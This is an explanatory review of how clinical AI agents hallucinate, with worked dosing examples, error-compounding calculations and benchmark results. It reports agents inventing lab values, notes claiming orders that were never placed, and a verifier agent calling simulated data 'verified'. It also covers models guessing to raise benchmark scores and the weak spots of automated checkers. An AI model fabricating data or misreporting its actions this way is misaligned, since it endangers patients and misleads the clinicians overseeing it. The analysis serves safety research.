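# Hallucination and unchecked reasoning in healthcare AI agents

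## Clinical agents, and what hallucination means in them

A clinical agent is software that uses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to carry out tasks in a hospital or clinic. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions about a patient, an agent runs the model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as looking up a blood result, calculating a dose or ordering a drug. Outside software performs the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model ends the task.

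Hospitals already have decision-support software, such as pop-ups that warn of drug interactions. According to Ardic (2026), clinical agents go beyond this because they plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt their next action to intermediate results. Ardic treats memory as optional and human oversight as a safeguard for deployment, not an intrinsic part of the agent. Whether a clinician sees an order before it takes effect therefore depends on how the hospital has set up the system.

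*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. An assisted agent makes suggestions, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks up the task and calls tools by itself, and a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. A fully autonomous agent would run a whole workflow and hand only the exceptions to a human (escalation). Zhu and colleagues judge that no current system fully reaches this level.

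### The loop

Xu (2026) describes one turn of the loop in *AI Agent Systems*, a general survey. The agent takes in an observation and retrieves relevant information from its memory. The model then proposes an action, which verifiers check. Only actions that pass are carried out, and they change both the environment and the memory from which the next turn starts. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a step, such as a rule, a program, another model or a person.

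Xu's scheme includes explicit verifiers, but a working agent can run with very little verification. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 test tasks drawn from real consultations between doctors, uses a simpler loop. The model receives the task and the complete history so far, may write out some reasoning, and emits one or more tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software with named fields instead of free text. The surrounding program sends each call, adds the result to the history and repeats the process until the model gives a final response or reaches a step limit. Its safeguards handle tool errors, overlong outputs and agents that get stuck, but they do not check the medical content. That is reasonable in a benchmark that grades the work afterwards, but it would leave a gap in a ward. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average, so there are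 many points where a false value can enter.

All of this leaves a log, called the trace, of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. How much a reader can learn from a trace varies. Liu and colleagues record every model response. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, instructs the model to reply with a read request, a write request or a finish command, and no other text. A trace in that format shows what the agent looked up and what it ordered, but not why it placed the order, so a checker has to infer the reason.

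Some designs are multi-agent systems, in which several model instances each have a role, exchange messages and produce a joint answer. Zhu and colleagues compare the more elaborate arrangements to a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists discuss a cancer case. Xu's survey lists specialisation and cross-checking as the benefits and harder coordination as the drawback. However, a second agent can cross-check a laboratory value only if it reads the laboratory entry itself, not just the first agent's message about it.

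### Reading from the record and writing to it

Most of an agent's tool calls go to the electronic health record (EHR), the system that stores a patient's data and accepts orders and notes. Software reaches it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that major commercial record systems support. FHIR divides the record into typed entries called resources. A diagnosis is a Condition, a laboratory value or a blood pressure is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a referral or an order for a scan is a ServiceRequest. A GET request reads resources without changing the record, and a POST request creates a new resource.

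*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agents 18 tools. Nine read from the record, three simulate writing to it, and the other six are for interviewing the patient and controlling the session. The writes carry the immediate danger, because a pharmacist and a nurse may act on a bad order, whereas a bad search leaves the record unchanged. Xu's survey recommends light checking for read-only queries and extra verification, more evidence or human confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. That advice has a weakness in medicine, because an error in an earlier read can lead to a bad order at the end of the task.

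The agent also never sees the whole record. Liu and colleagues formally treat each task as a decision problem under partial observation, in which the full record is the hidden state and the agent learns only what its searches return. Doctors work that way too. When a search finds nothing, an agent can easily conclude that the information isn't in the record, even though the search may have missed it.

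### What counts as a hallucination

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any model output that is "factually incorrect, logically inconsistent, or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence" and could change a clinician's decision. Its examples include an invented drug name and a non-existent trial said to have confirmed a treatment. The paper stresses that such errors are hard to spot because they read like competent medical writing and non-experts have little basis for judging them.

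This definition concerns what a model writes. An agent also acts, and for actions Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, offer a more exact scheme. They start from what the agent has before it at the moment of action: the task instruction, the history of its own steps, and what the environment has just returned. An action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to one or more of these. Their test cases come from office software, websites and programming, but clinical equivalents are easy to construct:

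- Unfaithful to the instruction: a doctor asks the agent to find out whether a potassium test is overdue and to order one if it is. The agent orders the test, and a potassium supplement as well, for which nobody asked.
- Unfaithful to the history: an early search returned a severe penicillin allergy. Fifteen steps later the agent prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.
- Unfaithful to what the environment returned: the agent tries to move from one patient's chart to the next and the switch fails. The first chart is still open, and the agent enters the second patient's order in it.

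The chart example is based on a case from Zhang and colleagues, in which an agent failed to switch between two coworkers' chat windows and sent one man's password to the other.

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, because an agent can also go wrong through ignorance or poor planning while representing its context correctly. Suppose an agent reads the correct kidney result and does the calculation properly, but picks the wrong dose because the model never learned the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues would call this an ordinary mistake, but under the medical definition from Kim and colleagues it is a hallucination, because clinical evidence does not support the dose. An agent can also make a false statement while staying faithful to its context, for example by copying a value that a technician filed under the wrong patient.

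Both failures can hurt someone, so the wider sense of hallucination is more useful for clinical agents. In this sense, a hallucination is an output or action that the agent presents as fact even though it is false or is not supported by the record, the tool results or medical evidence.

### Fragmented tool use

Fragmented tool use occurs when an agent makes many tool calls that together do not complete the task. It takes four main forms.

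An agent may omit a parameter from a tool call. In the tool set of *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, every call requires a patient identifier, and most of the read tools also accept an optional identifier for a single hospital admission. A call without the patient identifier is invalid, so a simple check can catch it. But if the agent omits the admission identifier, the search is no longer limited to the current stay, and a valid reply may include a creatinine result from two years ago.

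An agent may retrieve only some of the relevant entries and work as if it had them all. This is not always the model's fault. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, cut search results off at 6,000 characters when they ran MedAgentBench, and the framework of Liu and colleagues also shortens overlong outputs. Long records make such limits necessary in practice, but the limits mean that the decisive entry can match the search and still never reach the model.

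The agent may also retrieve all the data it needs but fail to combine it. Dosing a blood thinner can require the patient's age, weight, kidney test result and diagnosis, which are stored in different FHIR resources. All four may appear in the agent's trace while the final dose reflects only three. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions and found that retrieving the data and reasoning over it were both difficult, and that both affected the answers.

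Finally, an agent may describe an action that never took place. It may write in its note that the referral has gone out when the trace contains no POST request, or contains one that the server would refuse. This can happen in MedAgentBench, whose environment does not pass an agent's write requests to the record server because the server takes about 90 seconds to start. The environment checks only that the request parses as JSON, the text format in which FHIR data travels, and then reports success. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent requests to the server itself and found that it rejects one of the addresses to which their agents had sent orders. An agent that reports such an order as placed is faithful to what the environment returned, but the report is false. This error comes from the interface, not the model's reasoning, and the two are easy to confuse when only the final result is visible.

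Fragmented tool use and hallucination often occur together. When a search returns empty or incomplete results, a language model can fill the gap with something plausible.

### Checking the answer and checking the reasoning

Checking an answer means comparing the final output, such as an order or a diagnosis, with some standard. Checking the reasoning (reasoning validation) means examining the steps that led to that output, including the source of each input, before anyone acts on it. An invented case shows the difference.

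A man of 80 has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. He weighs 60 kg, and his blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.6 mg/dL. A doctor asks an agent to order rivaroxaban, a blood thinner. The dose depends on creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors commonly estimate with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. For a man the formula is:

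clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

With the true creatinine, his clearance is 60 × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.6), or about 31 mL/min. The US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Xarelto (revised March 2026), sets the dose for this use at 20 mg once a day when clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg when it is 50 or below, so the man should get 15 mg.

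Suppose the agent searches for creatinine with the wrong laboratory code and gets no result, and the model fills in 0.9 mg/dL, an unremarkable value. The formula then gives 60 × 60 ÷ (72 × 0.9), or about 56 mL/min. The agent orders 20 mg, a third more than the label allows for this patient, and the label warns that the drug can cause serious and fatal bleeding. There may be several checks before the patient receives the drug.

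| Check | What it compares | Result for the 20 mg order |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The order with the required fields and syntax | Pass: patient, drug, dose and frequency are all present |
| Arithmetic | The stated clearance with the formula, using the agent's inputs | Pass: 3,600 ÷ 64.8 is about 56 |
| Dose range | The dose with the label's doses for atrial fibrillation | Pass: the label has both 15 mg and 20 mg |
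| Dose for kidney function | The dose with the agent's stated clearance | Pass: 56 is above 50, so 20 mg is correct |
| Record | The creatinine in the calculation with the laboratory entry | Fail: 0.9 against 1.6 |

The format check in the table is already stricter than the one in MedAgentBench. The check of dose against kidney function passes the order because it uses the agent's clearance value without verifying it, even though it seems to be the safeguard this case needs. If it fetched the creatinine itself, it would catch the error, but it would then be a comparison with the record. A clinician who sees only the finished order, for a standard dose of a common drug, is no more able to catch the error than the software is.

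Small changes to the case show that an agent can invent a laboratory result and still order the correct dose. Had the model invented a creatinine of 1.4, the clearance would have come to about 36 and the order would have been for 15 mg, which is correct. That order would pass an answer check and would not harm this patient. For a man of this age and weight, the dose changes at a creatinine of exactly 1.0, so whether an invented value does harm depends on which side of that threshold it falls. For a woman of the same age and weight, the formula multiplies the result by 0.85, so the clearances from the real and invented values become roughly 27 and 47. Even the invented 0.9 then leaves the dose at 15 mg, and a test that scores only final orders would count her case as a success.

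A number like this can be compared with the record. Liu and colleagues do something similar when they grade agents. For some checkpoints, a program calculates a clinical score from the coded entries and compares it with the score in the agent's text. The program still has to pick the right entry, so it needs a rule about dates when a patient has thirty creatinine results. Other steps have no entry to match, such as judging whether this man's risk of bleeding outweighs his risk of stroke. For the judgements in their tasks, Liu and colleagues use a second language model to score the agent's reasoning against a written rubric.

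## How one unchecked error spreads: the theoretical argument

In the rivaroxaban case, the model invented a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL when its search found none. Two stages of training make this kind of error likely. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour and judge the result largely by its scores on standard tests.

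### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the pretraining stage by comparing two tasks. One is to write a valid statement. The other is to answer yes or no when asked whether a given statement is valid. Any model that writes can also do the second task, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. This link gives a lower bound on how often a pretrained model writes errors:

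error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong yes-or-no judgements) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of such statements in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't work it out from any pattern. Its yes-or-no judgement on a date is then wrong about half the time, and doubling that rate gives an error rate near 100% for the dates it writes.

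The argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know".

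One patient's creatinine level is an extreme example of a fact without a pattern. No general rule gives its value, and it was almost certainly not in the model's training data. The model therefore cannot recall the value and can only read it from the record or work without it. It can still generate a number that looks like a creatinine result, because its training data included many of them.

Hallucination is not inevitable, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. An agent could treat laboratory values the same way, by returning the recorded value or reporting that it found none.

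Most tests encourage guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

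The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and declining scores 0. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model does better by declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of 2025 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. These were trivia questions, so the scores don't measure error rates for clinical agents, but they suggest that an instruction to be careful is a weak safeguard by itself.

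One half of the explanation is better supported than the other. The pretraining bound is a theorem about an idealised setting. It is also provable that guessing maximises the score on a right-or-wrong test, but the claim that pursuing such scores makes finished models continue to hallucinate is an inference. The 2026 experiment does not test this claim, because it changed prompts and trained no models.

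### How a loop carries the error forward

When an agent invents a value, that value joins the history the model receives at the next step, whereas a chatbot's invented value sits in a reply that someone may read and doubt. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks, describes how errors accumulate as flawed intermediate outputs feed into later decisions, which then start from a situation the error has already altered. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical agent as keeping a running estimate of the patient's condition, and nothing in such an estimate distinguishes an invented number from a measured one.

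Suppose the agent in the rivaroxaban case invents the creatinine value at step 6. At step 7 it calculates a clearance of 56 mL/min, at step 10 it chooses 20 mg, and at step 12 it places the order. At step 13 it files a note that gives the creatinine as 0.9 and describes the kidney function as adequate for the full dose. Each step after the sixth follows correctly from the steps before it.

The note makes the error much harder to remove. A week later, a second agent summarises the chart and finds a creatinine of 0.9 in it. A checker that accepts any passage of the record as support would now approve the value, and would reject it only if it went back to the laboratory entry.

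There is some evidence that false beliefs persist in this way. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on question-answering and programming tasks. In the larger of their two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept and reused a false belief or other faulty state. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

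Noticing a problem did not help much either. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

These figures need some caution because a language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues report no measure of its agreement with human annotators. They studied only failures, so their results can't be used to estimate the share of errors that spread. None of the runs did damage in an outside system, so the sample is evidence that agents reuse false beliefs, but not evidence for the final stage, in which an agent writes a false belief into a shared record.

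### The arithmetic over 27 steps

The more steps an agent takes, the less likely it is to finish without an error. In PhysicianBench, agents make an average of 27 tool calls. If an agent gets each of 27 steps right 97% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, about 44% of runs (0.97²⁷) will have no errors.

The 97% is an illustration, not a measured rate, and small changes to it change the result a lot. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right, about 76% of runs are error-free, but at 95% only about 25% are. For 95% of runs to be error-free, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

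A checker that caught and repaired 80% of the errors at every step would cut the error rate per step from 3% to 0.6%, and about 85% of runs would be free of error. A model that made a fifth as many errors would give the same result without a checker. The calculation depends only on the product of the model's error rate and the checker's miss rate, so it can't show whether an unsafe workflow has a weak model or weak checking.

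To catch 80% of the agent's errors, a checker has to find errors that the agent missed. If the checker is instead a second copy of the same model and shares half of the agent's mistakes, it would approve that half and catch 80% of the rest, or 40% of the total.

| Set-up | Errors left per step | Runs free of error |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 3% | 44% |
| Checker that catches and repairs 80% of errors | 0.6% | 85% |
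| The same checker, blind to half of the errors | 1.8% | 61% |
| Checker that is blind to half and catches all the others | 1.5% | 66% |

The blind spot removes more than half of the checker's benefit. No matter how many checkers with this blind spot a hospital adds, the share of error-free runs cannot rise above about 66% (last row).

The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well a model checks its own answers. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The published scores imply that this check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only about a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining errors got through because the model gave the same wrong answer twice or judged two different answers to be consistent. The check also withheld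 between 8% and 27% of the answers that would have been correct.

Other automatic detection methods also have gaps. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of these methods, reports that those based on the model's uncertainty often miss errors the model makes with high confidence. Methods that compare a claim with outside sources avoid this problem but depend heavily on the quality of those sources. The survey finds no single method that works well in all circumstances.

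A checker's independence therefore depends mostly on what it reads, as the comparison with the laboratory entry showed in the rivaroxaban case. The annotations by Wang and colleagues also suggest this. The team estimates that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed 74% of the failures. Provenance, a recorded source for every stored fact, was the control that most often fitted a failure directly, and it would have rejected most of the fabrications. These are judgements about finished logs, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

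A checker can also reject correct work. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, only 25% of error-free 27-step runs (0.95^27) would pass without interruption, and the other 75% would be interrupted. To interrupt no more than one error-free run in ten, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% per step.

False alarms also make true alarms harder to recognise. Under the same assumptions, an average run contains 0.8 errors. The 80% checker raises about 0.65 true alarms and 1.3 false ones per run, so only one alarm in three points to a real error, or one in five with the shared blind spot. If each alarm goes to a clinician, most of the interruptions are unnecessary. If each alarm makes the agent redo the step, each false alarm gives it another chance to replace a correct value with a wrong one.

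### Testing the assumptions

Two conclusions do not depend on the invented 97%. A blind spot shared by the agent and its checker limits how much the checker can help at any error rate, and a false-alarm rate that looks small for one step can become large over a whole run. The percentages rest on assumptions that are partly wrong, and only measurements on real agents can replace them.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Each step starts from the agent's own earlier output, so one error makes another more likely. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were linked. If each of 27 steps is right 97% of the time but the errors may be linked in any way, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 19% to 97%. It is 19% if no two errors ever fall in the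 same run, since 27 × 3% = 81% of runs then contain an error, and 97% if all the errors fall in the same 3% of runs.

Errors probably also cluster on difficult patients. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps in four fifths of cases and on 11% of steps in the remaining fifth. The average error rate is still 3%, but about 62% of runs are now free of errors, compared with 44% in the simple calculation. Only about 4% of runs on difficult patients are free of errors, and the overall average hides this. If the checker also does worse on difficult cases, its average catch rate will overstate how well it does on them.

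Lin and colleagues show that asking an agent for its confidence at each step and multiplying the answers together can fail to avoid these problems. This can happen even when the confidence is accurate for each step taken separately, because the steps are linked. In their experiments, the agents' stated confidence was not very informative. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late. A rule that hands a case to a clinician when the agent's confidence drops would therefore rely on a poor signal.

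The calculation also treats all steps as equally important. Many searches don't affect the outcome, and an invented creatinine of 1.4 would have led to the right dose. If only 9 of the 27 steps can affect the outcome, 76% of runs have no error in those steps. But a wrong patient identifier at the first step can make every later step wrong.

Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared their findings with human labels that marked the decisive mistake in each of 88 runs. In 11 runs they identified a later mistake than the labelled one, mostly because the agents had corrected the labelled mistake and then failed because of a different one. In the calculation, self-correction lowers the share of errors that remain, just as a checker does. Measuring its true rate requires samples that include successful runs, where corrections are likely to be more common.

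The argument also assumes that the checker works equally well throughout a run, but checkers seem to do worse on longer runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the individual steps of other agents, accuracy in judging steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs, and accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. *DeFA* (2026), a method for locating the faulty step in a failed run, identifies the exact step in 46% of runs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17% of runs of 33 to 130 steps. It did better than the competing methods at both lengths. Finding the origin of a failure afterwards is a different task from checking each step as it happens, but both results favour checking early, while the history is short.

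Finally, some of the worst errors are missing steps. An agent that never looks up a patient's allergies may complete 27 correct steps and then prescribe a drug the patient cannot take. A checker that examines one step at a time has no faulty search to reject. To catch the omission, it needs a list of what the task requires, such as checking allergies, kidney function and current medicines before any new prescription, and must compare that list with the whole trace before the order goes out.

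## Tests in simulated clinics and record systems

Most tests of clinical agents take place in simulations. A language model plays the patient, or the agent searches a copy of a record system, so mistakes don't affect real patients. In the newest results, agents skip steps far more often than they get the diagnosis wrong.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. The agent has 32 turns to question a simulated patient, order examinations and record a diagnosis. To pass a case, it must name the right disease, make every tool call on the clinicians' list, follow their constraints on those actions and ask about every topic they marked as essential.

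| Model | Passed on everything | Correct diagnosis | Made all required tool calls | Essential topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed the whole assessment in only three in ten cases, but a checker that looked only at the diagnosis would approve nine in ten. A fairly diligent agent can still have a low completion rate. The median case requires five tool calls, and an agent with an independent 85% chance of making each call would make all five in 44% of cases. Not every skipped step is dangerous, since a doctor can reasonably reach some diagnoses without every examination on the list.

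Fang and colleagues raised and then removed the step limit on a subset of 50 cases, which helped only a little. Opus 5 rose from 34% to between 36% and 40%, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 28% to between 32% and 36%. Small differences mean little here because each case counts for two percentage points and each model had only one run per case.

### From simulated patients to simulated records

KlinikeBench follows the pattern of AgentClinic, an earlier test with four roles. The agent under test plays the doctor. The patient knows the symptoms but not the diagnosis, a measurement agent returns the results of any examination the doctor orders, and a moderator compares the doctor's final diagnosis with the correct one. Liu and colleagues note that diagnostic accuracy in AgentClinic could drop to a tenth of its level on static questions.

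Newer models vary much more. Fang and colleagues compared diagnosis after a conversation with diagnosis from a complete intake summary. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation, where it could also order tests, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did 34.5 points worse.

AgentClinic scores only the diagnosis, so a false statement along the way doesn't lower the score if the diagnosis is correct. A later audit of agents built on the OpenManus framework also used AgentClinic but examined the individual steps.

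*MedAgentBench* tests how agents work with medical records rather than with patients. Clinicians wrote its 300 tasks from ten templates, and most involve a single operation, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. The best model in the original 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of them. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's paper about its own healthcare model, reports 94.0% for that model and 93.7% for the best competitor.

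Before its extra training, the Cura model often chose the right clinical action but sent a request that the record server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. Training on such requests, together with a correction to the test set-up, raised a specialised version's score from 84.7% to 97.3%. The gain came largely from better-formed requests and the corrected test rather than better medical judgement. A server that rejects malformed orders already provides a deterministic check that takes little computation.

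FHIR-AgentBench has agents answer questions instead of placing orders. It scores retrieval and the answer separately, which helps distinguish an agent that fetched the wrong entries from one that misread the right ones. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) separates these problems by testing each model under three conditions. The model first gets the relevant records in a single prompt, then gets the same records inside an agent loop, and finally has to find them itself with 13 search tools. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the loop, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of having to search. When given the records in a single prompt, none of the ten models came close to a perfect score on any task.

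All of these tests give the agent a fairly clear request. In EHR-ChatQA, a simulated user asks the agent vague questions about data in a hospital database and refines or changes them during the conversation. The agent has to find out what the user means and match everyday words to the database's terms.

Sometimes an agent should answer that the record cannot settle the question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) scores agents separately on questions whose answer is yes, questions whose answer is no, questions for which evidence is lacking, and ambiguous questions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of 16 models, at 0.703. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on the "yes" questions but differed more where evidence was lacking, with Opus 5 at 0.667, GPT-5.4-mini at 0.441 and Kimi K2.7 Code at 0.353. An agent that misses a gap in the record makes the same error as the agent that filled in a creatinine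 of 0.9, and these scores suggest that the risk of this error depends considerably on the choice of model.

PhysAssistBench, the test in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, gives an agent brief instructions from a doctor, a patient to interview and a record to search. It has 324 sessions of four turns each, built from real hospital records. A second model marks each turn against a list of criteria. The agent passes a turn if it meets at least 60% of them, and passes the session if it passes all four turns.

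Claude Opus 4.7 did best on whole sessions in English, passing 67.7% of turns but only 23.5% of sessions. The session rate is close to the roughly 21% that the compounding calculation predicts (0.677⁴). When the pass threshold was 75% of the criteria, the model passed 8.0% of sessions.

All 14 models scored lower on turns that required interviewing a patient than on turns that relied on records, by an average of 26.4 points. The average score also fell by about 5 points when the doctor used a vague phrase such as "given all this" instead of spelling out the findings. Some failures had little to do with ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a number of turns in English that it passed in Chinese, and in 23% of those it skipped record searches in English that it made correctly in Chinese.

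PhysAssistBench does not grade tool calls directly, on the assumption that an agent must have looked up any correct value it reports. This is usually a safe assumption, but an agent that guessed correctly would get the same score.

### PhysicianBench

PhysicianBench has 100 longer tasks drawn from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues started with 185 cases and kept only those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. They altered the records to protect privacy, and a panel of 11 clinicians reviewed the tasks for accuracy and safety.

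Each agent works on a running copy of a record server, so its orders appear in the record, unlike in MedAgentBench. The 670 checkpoints, five to nine per task, use three types of grader. Code graders search the server for the expected order, such as a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. The other two types, described earlier, are a program that checks a calculated score and a language model that marks against a rubric. The agent solves a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

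The most recent results on these tasks come from *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026), which ran eight models three times each. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 38%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 reached 17%. Tang and Wang describe the score as the chance of at least one success in three attempts, but all the scores are whole percentages, which their formula would rarely produce, so it is unclear exactly what the scores measure. Liu and colleagues had reported 57.4% for GPT-5.5 on a measure of the same name.

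The original results, from May 2026, are easier to interpret. In the table, pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single run, averaged over three runs, and pass^3 is the share solved in all three runs.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
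| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |

The benchmark's own leaderboard has no model newer than GPT-5.5, so today's best agents may do better. Scores also look low partly because failing one checkpoint fails the whole task. In Tang and Wang's runs, GPT-5.5 completed about 80% of the intermediate steps and Claude Sonnet 5 about 78%, but they finished very different numbers of whole tasks.

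### Where the failures fall

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by type and concluded that the main bottleneck is clinical reasoning rather than tool use or access to data. Their website lists the six checkpoints of one sample task.

| Type of checkpoint | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 | Checkpoints in the sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% | 3 of 6 |
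| Action execution | 18.8% | 19.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Documentation | 18.4% | 28.1% | 1 of 6 |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% | 10.0% | 1 of 6 |

The failure shares alone do not support the conclusion. If half of all checkpoints test reasoning, as in the sample task, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if every type failed equally often. With that mix, the average agent would fail reasoning checkpoints at almost exactly the overall rate, and action and documentation checkpoints slightly more often. One task can't establish the mix for all 100, and the breakdown does not include the number of checkpoints of each type, which is needed to compare their failure rates.

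The categories also record where a failure showed up, which may not be where it began. An agent that never retrieves a kidney test result may fail the retrieval checkpoint, the reasoning checkpoint that depends on the result, and the documentation checkpoint for the note. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in more detail and found that most documentation failures followed from earlier errors.

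PhysAssistBench avoids the first of these problems by reporting a score for each type of task. The models it tested averaged 82.6% on looking up a single fact, 76.1% on writing to the record, 54.9% on clinical reasoning and 47.5% on gathering data from several sources. Gathering data scored lower than reasoning, but that category includes many of the patient interviews, which were difficult for all the models. In both benchmarks, agents struggled when they had to put several pieces of information together, but the results do not show whether searching or reasoning is the weaker part.

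### How much of the failure is hallucination

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely drew outright wrong conclusions. Most of their reasoning failures were incomplete answers or near misses, in which the agent reached the right area of medicine but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning that the rubric required. Such an omission may be dangerous, but the agent has not presented anything false as fact.

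Most of the action failures were also omissions, in which the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. Whether this counts as hallucination depends on the note's wording. A note that reports a scan as ordered is false, and a doctor who believes it will not order the scan. If the note only recommends the scan, the doctor can still order it. Liu and colleagues do not separate these two cases. A program could find both by checking each action in the note for a matching order on the server.

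Some failures were clearly hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking a proton-pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. In the cases that GPT-5.5 solved and Opus 4.6 did not, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 differed mainly in reporting chart data more faithfully and covering more of the required items. It also made more tool calls. They attribute its lead to this thoroughness, not to better medical knowledge. Searching more is not enough by itself, though, since Kimi K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and solved far fewer tasks.

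In one failed run that Liu and colleagues reproduce in detail, an agent read the right evidence and still contradicted it. The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol. In the primary form, Addison's disease, the adrenal glands fail and usually stop making a second hormone, aldosterone, as well. In the secondary form, the glands don't get the signal to make cortisol, but they still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone replaces aldosterone, so it treats the primary form and not the secondary one.

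Claude Opus 4.6 found a telephone note that described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency", diagnosed in 2019 and attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent called the note very informative, but its final plan diagnosed Addison's disease, mainly because of a high result for renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. The plan recommended starting fludrocortisone, which could give this patient high blood pressure, low potassium and too much fluid. The run took 44 tool calls and passed two of its six checkpoints.

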